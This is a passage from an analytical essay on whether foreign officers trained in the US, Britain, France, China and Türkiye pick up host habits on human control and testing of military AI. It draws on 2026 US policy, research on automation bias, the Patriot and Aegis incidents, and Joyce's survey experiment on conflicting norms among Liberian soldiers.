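Grewal also asked about matters on which France and the United States are alike, such as whether the armed forces should have a single chief of staff and whether parliament should have a military adviser. The two groups did not clearly differ on these questions or in their support for democracy. If the US-trained officers had simply been more political, they would probably have wanted the army to have more influence on these matters too. The 2018 estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

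The length of an officer's stay made no difference to the results. Atkinson would expect longer contact to have more effect, though surveys this small could easily have missed such a difference. If short stays work as well as long ones, a host's bad habits could spread through brief courses too.

The surveys measured attitudes. The nearest thing to evidence of conduct is a political party that Ettabaa and other retired officers founded. Three of its five founders had studied in the United States. The party ran unsuccessfully for parliament in 2019 and tried to run a retired general, also US-trained, for president.

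### What American conduct looks like in 2026

Copying becomes a serious concern for AI when a host acts differently from what its courses teach. In a strategy issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. It listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to be eliminated where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. The newest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

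Pete Hegseth, who heads the department and signed the strategy, argues in it that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the department's head of research, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past.

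The strategy still includes some testing. Hegseth wants units to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and receive improved versions quickly. Such trials could expose failures that laboratory tests would miss, such as the one involving the delivery lorries in the major's drone footage. But a unit already using a system has less reason to conclude that it should never have received the system.

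The office that checks the testing of major weapons has also shrunk. Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025, and the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports his reasoning that the cuts would save $300 million a year and that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good weapons.

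A year later, Congress's auditor, GAO, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but weakened oversight. It reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The testing office, DOT&E, maintains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

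The rule on human control is less clear-cut. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Also in June, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would supply much of that definition. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would also write the directive's reviews into law and create a database of failures and near misses. But the committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

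Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the forces' scattered drone programmes. It is planned to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission, which focuses on building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers.

The United States also declined to endorse *Pathways to Action* in February. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes no American official on the reason. Delegates at the summit attributed other countries' hesitation to tension between Washington and its European allies. The United States most likely declined for the reason its officials had given at the United Nations a few months earlier, that global control of military AI would be counterproductive.

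### The dispute over targeting

American use of AI to choose targets has attracted much more attention than any of these documents. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike hit a school. According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), an algorithm reportedly identified the target from allegedly outdated data, and the people who reviewed it did not catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a potential war crime.

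If this account is correct, having a person involved did not help. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Other reports suggest that reviewers will have to work faster. In April, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarises internal documents that Bloomberg had seen. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described software agents that would speed up the choice of targets.

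A commander who receives options in seconds could still take an hour to choose among them. To learn good habits from commanders, a foreign student would need to see whether they take that time.

### How other hosts compare

**Britain** endorsed *Pathways to Action*, and in 2022 its defence ministry adopted ethical principles for AI that include human responsibility and reliability. It is also expanding its military AI quickly. Cole and Wilkinson report that its investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 Britain agreed to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to add safeguards such as mandatory testing.

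Britain also depends heavily on American technology. A foreign officer at a British staff college might hear British principles in class and then watch classmates use American software. If Grewal is right, watching them use the software could leave a stronger impression than the teaching.

**France** has also endorsed the text, and in 2019 its defence minister said that France would not let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. Its schools have taught many officers from its former colonies. According to a study that Grewal cites, between 1,000 and 2,000 African officers studied there each year in the 1990s and 2000s. A French preference for keeping people in charge could therefore spread widely, provided students saw French units act on it.

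NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to test AI throughout its life and to be able to switch it off. NATO's schools are unusual hosts because the alliance's members disagree. The United States has turned down *Pathways to Action*, which many other members have endorsed. A student in a NATO classroom may see several national habits at once and copy the one most like their own country's. NATO's planned guide for AI instructors, as far as its updates show, is mostly about using AI to teach.

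China did not endorse the text, though it has affirmed that people must keep control of AI. It leads American colleges in teaching Latin American and Caribbean officers, which makes it the main rival host in that region. How much those students could copy would depend on how closely they lived and worked with Chinese officers. Foreigners taught in separate classes would see little of the host beyond its lecturers.

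**Türkiye** is an endorser, according to a list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It attracts some of the same officers as the larger hosts, and five people in Grewal's second survey had trained there. It also exports armed drones to many countries. Buyers may learn Turkish habits from the instructors who come with the aircraft, without attending a Turkish college. Those instructors would be teaching people to fly a system their government had already bought, so it would be late to start asking how well it works.

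A government's policy is a poor guide to what its instructors say about AI, and even less reliable as a guide to what visiting officers see them do. The five hosts differ more in what they have signed than in how interested they are in acquiring AI.

### What a foreign student can see

The main weakness in applying Grewal's findings to AI is that targeting is largely secret, while voting and cabinet appointments are public. A Tunisian in Kansas could learn about voting and appointments from a newspaper or over dinner, but few foreign students will sit beside an American officer who is deciding whether to accept an algorithm's recommendation in a war.

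Visiting officers can still copy what they see. They can read Hegseth's strategy and watch how their classmates use AI for staff work. Those on joint exercises may notice the effect of another of his rules, which requires a funding review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

*AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes a two-day course that US Army War College faculty taught to Pennsylvania National Guard personnel in February 2026. Students learned to divide a task into parts and decide which, if any, to give to AI. The instructors stressed that human judgement and oversight remain essential, and they also told students to make a habit of using AI. The course was for Americans and concerned office work more than weapons, but foreign students at the War College may well pick up similar habits.

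A visiting major could pick up a good habit from classmates who check every figure in an AI summary before sending it to a general, or a bad one from classmates who forward the summary unread. In either case, the major would not have learned how Americans check a target.

Visiting officers also see more of the United States than the Pentagon's own conduct. The newspapers that reported the cuts to the test office also reported auditors' criticism of those cuts. An officer from a country where nobody may question the defence ministry could find the criticism more surprising than the cuts. Debate in the host country also influenced one of Grewal's French-trained officers, who opposed votes for soldiers because he had followed France's debate on whether to let them form unions.

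Visiting officers may also decide not to copy the host. The argument assumes that they admire the host's military, and the strike on the school may have reduced that admiration. An officer could come home from Washington convinced that an army must check how old its target data is.

Still, a small army can copy the American attitude to "blockers" much faster than it can build a test range, which takes years. The United States is cutting a testing system that it built up over decades, and it still has laboratories, ranges and experienced engineers. The major's army may have one officer with a laptop. If it copied the American attitude, it would have the speed without most of the checks that remain in the American system.

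### Comparing graduates by host

A good study would start with a country that, like Tunisia, sends similar officers to several hosts and places them according to vacancies. Researchers would question the officers before they left, at the end of the course and two years later. They would describe the drone software that its supplier had tested only over desert, and ask each officer on a five-point scale how willing he or she would be to use it over towns next week. Like Grewal, they would also ask about matters on which the hosts do not differ, such as how often to service an aircraft, to check whether one group was simply more cautious about everything.

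The study would need more people than he had. A standard formula gives the number of officers required from each host:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If σ were 1.2 points, detecting a half-point difference would require about 90 officers per host, or 450 for five hosts. A full-point difference would require about 23 per host. Grewal's second survey had 19 French-trained respondents and 28 US-trained ones.

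Researchers would also have to know what each course taught, or they could attribute to the hosts' example what officers had learned in class. The most informative comparison would be between officers who had the same lessons on testing but saw their hosts behave differently. If those who saw their hosts skip a trial were more willing to use the drone software, copying would be the likely reason.

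Comparing graduates of British and American courses could help show whether visiting officers copy what a host says or what it does. Britain endorses the norms and the United States currently does not, though both are acquiring military AI quickly. If visitors copy public statements, graduates of British courses should be more careful with AI than graduates of American ones. If they copy what they see officers do, and British and American officers use AI in much the same way, the two groups should differ little.

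Another test is to compare officers trained at different times. Those who studied in the United States in 2023 were there while the government was promoting its Political Declaration, and those who came in 2026 arrived after it had stopped. If visitors form their views during the course, the earlier group should still be keener on testing when researchers question both groups in 2028. If they keep following the host for decades, as Ettabaa did, the two groups may give the same answers, and a policy change in Washington could influence officers who went home years ago.

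## Can human control and testing be taught in a course?

An officer can believe that people should control military AI and still approve a target that a machine got wrong. Control is partly a skill, because someone has to notice the error, often within seconds and with little information. Testing depends less on any one person. Even if all its officers believe in testing, an army needs data, equipment, engineers and money to test drone software over a town.

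The four views of exchanges have different implications for human control and testing. A change of belief could explain why a major comes home wanting a local trial, but the major would still have to get one. The view that courses teach skills better than restraint gives some reason for hope, because catching a machine's mistakes is a skill. A friend abroad can't help with a decision that takes seconds, and copying classmates helps only if those classmates are good at catching errors.

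### Patriot and Aegis

Some of the longest experience of supervising automated weapons comes from air defence. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared how the two services used them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing Patriot's default, and crews trained largely through rote drills. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each radar contact, even when Aegis could do it for them, and a 1991 manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

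Each service had at least one disaster. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews trusted the system too readily and shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending. Researchers call this kind of mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, algorithm aversion.

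According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders had tried to restore human control before the F-18 was hit by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When the system reported an incoming missile, a battalion-level officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The system had mistaken radar interference for a missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

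The officer had the authority to decide, but either did not know or forgot what the order would do. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, had warned in 1992 about over-reliance on its automatic mode. After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its courses and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it hardly lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of incident occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. A college that rewrites its lessons still can't keep a crew together for another year.

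### What experiments have found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries performed a military task. They had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

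After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. An officer who knows nothing about AI might therefore rely on it more after learning a little in a short course. The evidence for this is limited, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people without teaching anyone, and changing an answer was sometimes the right thing to do. Only 25 of the participants could answer both quiz questions about AI, so a moderate background in 2022 may be less than an ordinary officer has now.

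An experiment with radiologists suggests that expertise in one's own field only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. A real product might fail much less often, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday practice.

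A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. A randomly chosen group received advice containing deliberate errors, while the others received advice without them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but because all of them had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

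*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the most relevant military study, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
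| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the algorithm. They also paid attention to whether their source had been extensively tested, while the young public hardly did. This is encouraging for the norm on testing, but the cadets had only a label to go on. A supplier could truthfully put the same label on the major's drone software, which had passed its tests over open desert.

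It is less clear that West Point's teaching made the difference. In the practice rounds, the public scored about as well as they would have by guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, answered three years later, and were training for a job in which such decisions matter. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the training was the cause.

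They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean that cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. This result is hard to interpret because the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to what we would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If so, some of the "rejections" were probably rounds where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

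Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its participants were about 22 and all attended the same American academy. A mid-career foreign major might be less prone to this bias because of experience, or more prone after years of working with equipment that rarely failed.

Officers may also find errors harder to check than the cadets did. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft at hand, but a major looking at a grey shape in drone footage may have no second source to compare it with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to verify. The AI's explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

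### What a reviewer catches, and what it costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone software makes 200 recommendations in a week, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks all 200. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Errors let through | Correct recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough time | 60% of 20 | 10% of 180 | 8 | 18 |
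| Under time pressure | 20% of 20 | 5% of 180 | 16 | 9 |
| Suspicious of everything | 80% of 20 | 40% of 180 | 4 | 72 |

Time pressure doubles the errors that get through, from 8 to 16. The suspicious reviewer lets only 4 through but rejects 72 good recommendations, some of which might have warned of a real attack. A course that only tells students how often AI fails could easily make them this suspicious. Students need practice with both good and bad recommendations, with feedback, to learn to tell them apart.

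Which reviewer is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If acting on an error does ten times as much harm as losing a correct recommendation, the unhurried reviewer's total harm is 98 (8 × 10 + 18), the suspicious one's is 112 and the hurried one's is 169. If it does more than 13.5 times as much, the suspicious reviewer does the least harm. A course can teach officers to do this calculation, but somebody in the army has to set the ratio.

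Good software makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because people who rarely see errors stop looking for them. If only 2 of the 200 recommendations were wrong and the reviewer caught just 20 percent of the errors, 1.6 would get through on average, which is still far fewer than 8. But if the army then moved the software to a town where 20 were wrong again, the same inattentive reviewer would let 16 through. Human control is therefore more useful when the army has tested the system where it will be used.

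Rare events also cause problems, because false alarms can outnumber real attacks even when a system seldom errs. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries faced nine missile attacks amid 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a system had mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. An instructor can explain this simple arithmetic in ten minutes, and it would still apply to newer software.

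### What instructors see in the classroom

Military colleges can already observe officers deciding when to trust AI, because their students use it for coursework. Woessner (2025), in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, reports that students at the US Army War College readily challenged their classmates but deferred to a chatbot on controversial questions. The chatbot seldom gave a definite answer, but the way it framed a debate steered students towards one side.

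Devine and Graham (2026), in *Change or Just Cheating?*, report that officers in the US Army's education system increasingly use AI to write their essays and even theses, despite restrictions. Some admitted spending more time on fooling AI detectors than on their own ideas. Devine teaches in that system and Graham recently graduated from it. These are two officers' observations, and they acknowledge that hard evidence is limited because such cheating is difficult to prove. Still, it is a problem for anyone who wants to teach the norms through essays, because a student could get a good mark for a paper on automation bias that a chatbot wrote.

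Instructors disagree about how to respond. James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College wants students and teachers to use AI in everything they do. His *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025) called resistance futile, and he went further that November in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (2025), published in Small Wars Journal. After about four hours of instruction, his students were using AI to argue against their own conclusions and building agents that imitated Henry Kissinger. Lacey denies that any of them are surrendering their judgement, pointing out that they are around 40 and know that AI makes things up.

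His evidence is the students' mostly enthusiastic accounts of their own use, and he did not test whether they caught errors. The very experienced radiologists were professionals too, and a wrong suggestion still nearly halved their accuracy. People who know that a machine can make mistakes may still miss one when it happens.

Woessner wants students to use AI but also to pass regular checkpoints without it. He wants instructors to ask what the AI left out of each answer and whether another system would frame the question differently, and to praise students who find flaws. In his reply to Lacey, *The Limits of A.I. in Military Education* (RealClearEducation, 2026), he again rejects a choice between banning AI and letting it replace students' reading and reasoning. Devine and Graham would combine assessments that AI can't complete, such as briefing a senior officer on an unfolding situation,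 with others that grade how well students work with AI. They also want colleges to open their AI tools to the hundreds of international students. International students who can't use the tools would hear about automation bias but not practise guarding against it.

In War on the Rocks, Benjamin Jensen proposes making the schools smaller and more elite, with students' solutions to real problems feeding back into military AI. Such schools would presumably have fewer places for foreign students and might not want to show them that work.

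At the Army's staff college in Leavenworth, Anthony Joyce has tried to use AI in teaching as a way to practise human control. In Small Wars Journal's *AI-First Professional Military Education* (2026), he argues that instructors should practise questioning an AI's grades before anyone asks commanders to question its targets. The grades from his AI assistant, Athena, were within five percentage points of the instructor's on 84 percent of 50 exams. Athena also exposed contradictions in the college's exam instructions.

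The idea is sensible, but Joyce's test measured how often Athena agreed with instructors who had already graded the papers, not whether an instructor who saw Athena's grade first would notice a bad one. Joyce also has the software imitate 50 graders, some strict and some lenient, so that the user can see where they differ, which may encourage doubt. But all 50 run on the same model and could make the same mistake, so an officer who treats their agreement as 50 independent opinions would be badly misled.

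Students at Leavenworth get some practice in checking AI output. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, shows staff groups meeting during an exercise to review an AI's account of how the enemy would react. Katsarov (2026), in *AI‑Driven Simulation For Officer Training*, proposes going further with simulators that change the scenario in response to what cadets do, because cadets can learn to predict a scripted one. The Patriot crews struggled when events did not follow the script, which suggests that such simulators could help.

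Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, want academies to make officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, challenge one another's use of AI, and keep ways of working without it. An officer could easily take these habits home, but nobody appears to have tested them on officers yet.

### What testing needs besides a trained officer

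A course with enough practice could make the major a better reviewer within months, but it could not get the major's army to test its software. The table shows what the army would need for that and what a course could contribute.

| Need | For the drone software | What a course can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Footage of local towns, with every vehicle correctly labelled | How to choose a fair sample |
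| A range | Somewhere to fly in bad weather and under jamming | Which conditions to include |
| Engineers | People who can run the software and find out why it fails | What to ask them, and how to read the answers |
| Contract terms | A right to test before paying, and to test again after updates | Which terms to ask for |
| Authority to refuse | Someone who can reject the system even if the ministry wants it | How to present the evidence |

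Collecting test data can be expensive in itself. Suppose the army wants to be 95 percent sure that the software mistakes fewer than one delivery lorry in a hundred for a military vehicle. The software would have to classify about 300 delivery lorries without a mistake, because a system with a 1 percent error rate would pass that test only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The lorries should all be different, since 300 frames of one parked lorry would show little about how the software handles others. The major could learn this calculation in an afternoon, but the army would still need the footage.

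The best time to ask for a test is before signing the contract. The American advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so governments should certify systems before awarding a contract. Hawley similarly complained in 2017 that most Pentagon evaluation came too late for developers to change much of the design, and that programme offices worried mainly about schedules and funding. An army that buys a finished product from abroad usually has less influence over the design than the Pentagon had, so its main power is to refuse to buy.

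An army also needs a way for soldiers and engineers to talk to each other. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes an earlier Patriot accident in which the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time. Specialists had written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. An officer trained in testing might have thought to tell the specialists how crews really used the computer, but the army would have had to provide a way to reach them.

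Some of what a course teaches about testing will go out of date very quickly. A lesson on the quirks of a particular product may not stay accurate for a whole academic year. Joyce ran Athena on two commercial models, and one of them was already deprecated by the time his article appeared in May 2026. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that four AI models passed a mock version of the college's oral examination in February 2026, so an instructor whose slides from 2023 say that chatbots can't discuss strategy would be teaching something false.

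Lessons about people stay useful longer than lessons about specific products. Hawley's 1992 paper described the main problems that appeared with the Patriot missile system eleven years later. A course could reasonably spend most of its time on how people come to over-trust machines, how to sample, and what to ask a supplier, using current products as examples.

Skills fade too, and a host can't give refresher courses to officers who have gone home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A graduate could start such drills at home with few resources, by slipping a few known errors into an exercise.

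### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether a course works by offering a module on control and testing to officers chosen at random. The others would take an equally long module on something else, such as using AI for staff work. Random assignment should spread officers who were already careful with AI evenly between the two groups. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a possible model for the module, a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then practiced with a chatbot.

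At the end of the course, each officer would do two tasks. In the first, the officer would review a set of recommendations under a time limit, and researchers would count the errors caught and the correct recommendations rejected. In the second, the officer would receive the supplier's brochure for the drone software, its desert test results and a request to approve it for use over towns. Researchers would record whether the officer asked for a local trial. The instructions would not mention testing, because that would give away the answer.

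Suppose half the officers would ask for a trial without the module, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60 percent. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

That assumes each officer is assigned separately. In practice a college would probably assign whole seminars, since students who share a room would talk about the module. Students in one seminar also have the same instructor and influence one another, so each additional student adds less information than a student from another seminar would. If seminars have 16 members and the correlation between members' answers is 0.05, the number of officers needed grows by a factor of 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.75. Each group then needs about 675 officers, or 43 seminars.

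Studying only foreign officers would be much harder. The Air Force seminars that Atkinson described had about two foreign officers each. With so few per seminar, the correlation within seminars hardly affects the sample size needed, and about 404 foreign officers per group would be enough. But that would take about 200 seminars per group, more than a single college is likely to have in a year. Researchers could combine several colleges and years, or work with the regional centres, where most participants are foreign.

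A year later, researchers would contact the officers again and give them a different case, perhaps software that predicts when trucks will break down, so that they could not rely on remembering the earlier case about lorries. Some officers would have moved or lost interest by then. If 30 percent did not reply, the trial would need to start with 550 officers per group instead of 385, even if each officer were assigned separately.

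The researchers would also ask whether anyone had tested the AI systems the officer dealt with at work and, if not, what had been missing. An officer might have asked for a trial and been told that the army had no footage, no engineers and no contractual right to run one. That officer would have learned the lesson, even though the army still could not act on it.

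## Do taught norms hold when they conflict with orders, loyalty or speed?

A major who knows how to check a machine's advice may still receive an order to skip the check. This is a norm conflict, in which obeying one accepted norm means breaking another. Soldiers face these conflicts because armies teach them both to obey and to protect.

In April 1979 several thousand people marched in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, against a plan to raise the price of rice. President William Tolbert personally ordered soldiers to fire. They obeyed, and more than 40 protesters died. Resentment of the order contributed to a bloody coup the following year. By then the United States had been training Liberia's army for 18 years, hoping to teach it respect for both human rights and civilian authority.

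In *Mixed Messages* (2021), an early version of the article *Soldiers' Dilemma*, the political scientist Renanah Miles Joyce uses the killings to introduce the question of what happens to soldiers' support for these two norms when a president's order makes it impossible to follow both. Most research on training had overlooked this question.

### The experiment in Liberia

After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States rebuilt the country's army from scratch. Two American contractors did most of the training between 2006 and 2008. The first recruits spent three weeks on the laws of war, human rights and relations between soldiers and civilians. The contractors dropped these lessons when money ran short, though later courses still covered the norms. Recruits joined in eight groups up to 2015, and only the first five had American training. Joyce could therefore compare soldiers with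 and without that training in the same army.

In December 2017 a local survey firm questioned 270 soldiers, about 15 percent of the force, drawn at random from unit rosters across the country. A randomly chosen group heard a story in which business owners strike over a tariff increase and protesters fill the streets. The police are managing, but the president wants to send a forceful message and calls in the army. The military commander refuses to send soldiers.

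Liberian army leaders helped Joyce write the story and considered the president's order clearly illegal. Soldiers who heard it chose one of three opinions: the order was illegal and the army was right to stay away, the order was legal and the army should have gone, or it didn't matter as long as the army followed its commander and stayed united. The other soldiers heard no story and answered a similar question about peacekeeping.

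Everyone then rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that the army should put the people's security before the government's. They also answered questions about democracy and its alternatives, such as army rule.

| Measure | Effect of the story on all soldiers | Effect on soldiers with American training |
|---|---|---|
| Putting people before the government | Fell by nearly 0.25 points | Clear fall |
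| Choosing the answer about cohesion | About twice as likely | Clear rise |
| Preferring democracy, rejecting army rule | No clear change | No clear change |

A fall of 0.25 points is modest, equal to one soldier in four moving down one step on the scale.

Among the 144 soldiers who heard no story, those with more American training supported human rights and democracy more strongly, even after Joyce controlled for education, wealth and rank. The training therefore seems to have worked when soldiers weren't presented with a conflict.

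### Why soldiers might fall back on loyalty

Joyce's explanation is that people usually follow a norm without weighing the consequences. When two norms conflict, soldiers can't follow both, so they start to consider how each choice would affect them. Refusing a president could end a career, and firing on a crowd could turn the country against the army. Soldiers can decide by choosing whatever preserves cohesion, the bonds that let them act together. Standing by one's comrades is also a norm, and it usually serves a soldier's own interests. Cohesion becomes more urgent in a crisis, since an argument over whether to obey could split the army.

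Months of drill and teamwork under American instructors built cohesion, though the instructors didn't teach it as a norm. On this account, the best-trained soldiers care more about human rights and also have more to lose if the army breaks apart.

When two norms conflict, an army's loyalty does not determine which one it will break. Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they might do if human rights and civilian control came into conflict, and they immediately answered "Egypt." They meant 2011, when Egypt's army promised not to fire on protesters. Two years later, it removed an elected government, and abuses rose sharply.

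One result supports the explanation fairly well. Soldiers who thought their own unit worked badly together were more likely to choose the cohesion answer after hearing the story, as expected if they feared a split. However, soldiers who said their unit treated tribes or religions unequally were less likely to choose it, perhaps because they already felt little loyalty to the army.

### Other explanations

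Many officials think soldiers break norms because they had too little training in them. After American-trained soldiers took part in Mali's 2012 coup, the general in charge of US forces in Africa said trainers had probably spent too little time on values and ethics. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* describes some support for this view from Bell's survey of US Army cadets. The cadets' views moved towards protecting civilians, but the largest change seemed to require four years at West Point, mostly cut off from civilian life.

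Joyce argues that the Liberian soldiers had absorbed the norms, because those with the most training supported them most in calm conditions. But some may only have been giving the approved answer. The trained soldiers' scores also started higher and had more room to drop, so they could have fallen more even if the story affected everyone the same way.

Scholars more often blame divergent interests. The host wants a restrained partner, while the sending state wants equipment and a stronger army, so the norms never matter much to anyone. This explanation fits the Liberian results less well, because it gives no reason for trained soldiers to support the norms more when nothing is at stake. Joyce's account also relies on interests, but she thinks soldiers hold the norms sincerely until a conflict makes them weigh what they would lose by following them.

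### How much the experiment can show

The result on cohesion is weaker than the doubling suggests. Soldiers who heard no story could choose an answer about completing a peacekeeping mission, which is different from sticking together. Joyce acknowledges that this difference in wording prevents a firm conclusion. The commander in the story had also refused to act against the protesters, so a soldier who wanted the army to follow its commander was siding with the officer who had protected the protesters.

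Joyce also asked soldiers what the army's motto, "A force for good", meant to them. Those who had heard the story mentioned unity or permanence somewhat more often. But they had just heard the phrase "sticks together", which may have prompted those answers.

The comparison between trained and untrained soldiers has a different problem. Only 49 people in the survey had no American training, of whom 22 heard the story and 27 did not. If their answers had a standard deviation of one point, the 95 percent margin of error on the effect would be:

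1.96 × √(1/22 + 1/27) ≈ 0.56

That is more than twice the fall among all soldiers, so the story could have affected untrained soldiers just as much without the survey detecting it. The trained soldiers had also served longer and joined closer to the war.

Joyce calls the study a plausibility probe, a first check on whether a theory deserves more work. It measured attitudes in one small army that had few veterans and no older habits to unlearn. Conduct may follow a different pattern. In her dissertation, *Exporting Might and Right*, Joyce found that African countries with more US training between 1999 and 2010 had less repression and less military interference in politics, although rapid increases in training were associated with worse outcomes. The experiment makes it plausible that a conflict weakens support for a taught norm, but it gives much less reason to believe that training increases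 this effect.

### When political leaders undo the training

Officers who keep to a norm under pressure may still lose their posts. *Putting the Civilian Back in Civil-Military Relations*, by Joyce and Rachel Tecott, compares the armies that the United States built in Iraq from 2003 to 2014 and in Liberia from 2006 to 2016. Joyce and Tecott argue that American advisers can persuade soldiers to adopt norms when conditions are favourable, but that civilian leaders have the decisive influence. A leader who fears a coup may promote loyalists over capable officers or set parts of the army against one another. Such measures worked against what the advisers had taught.

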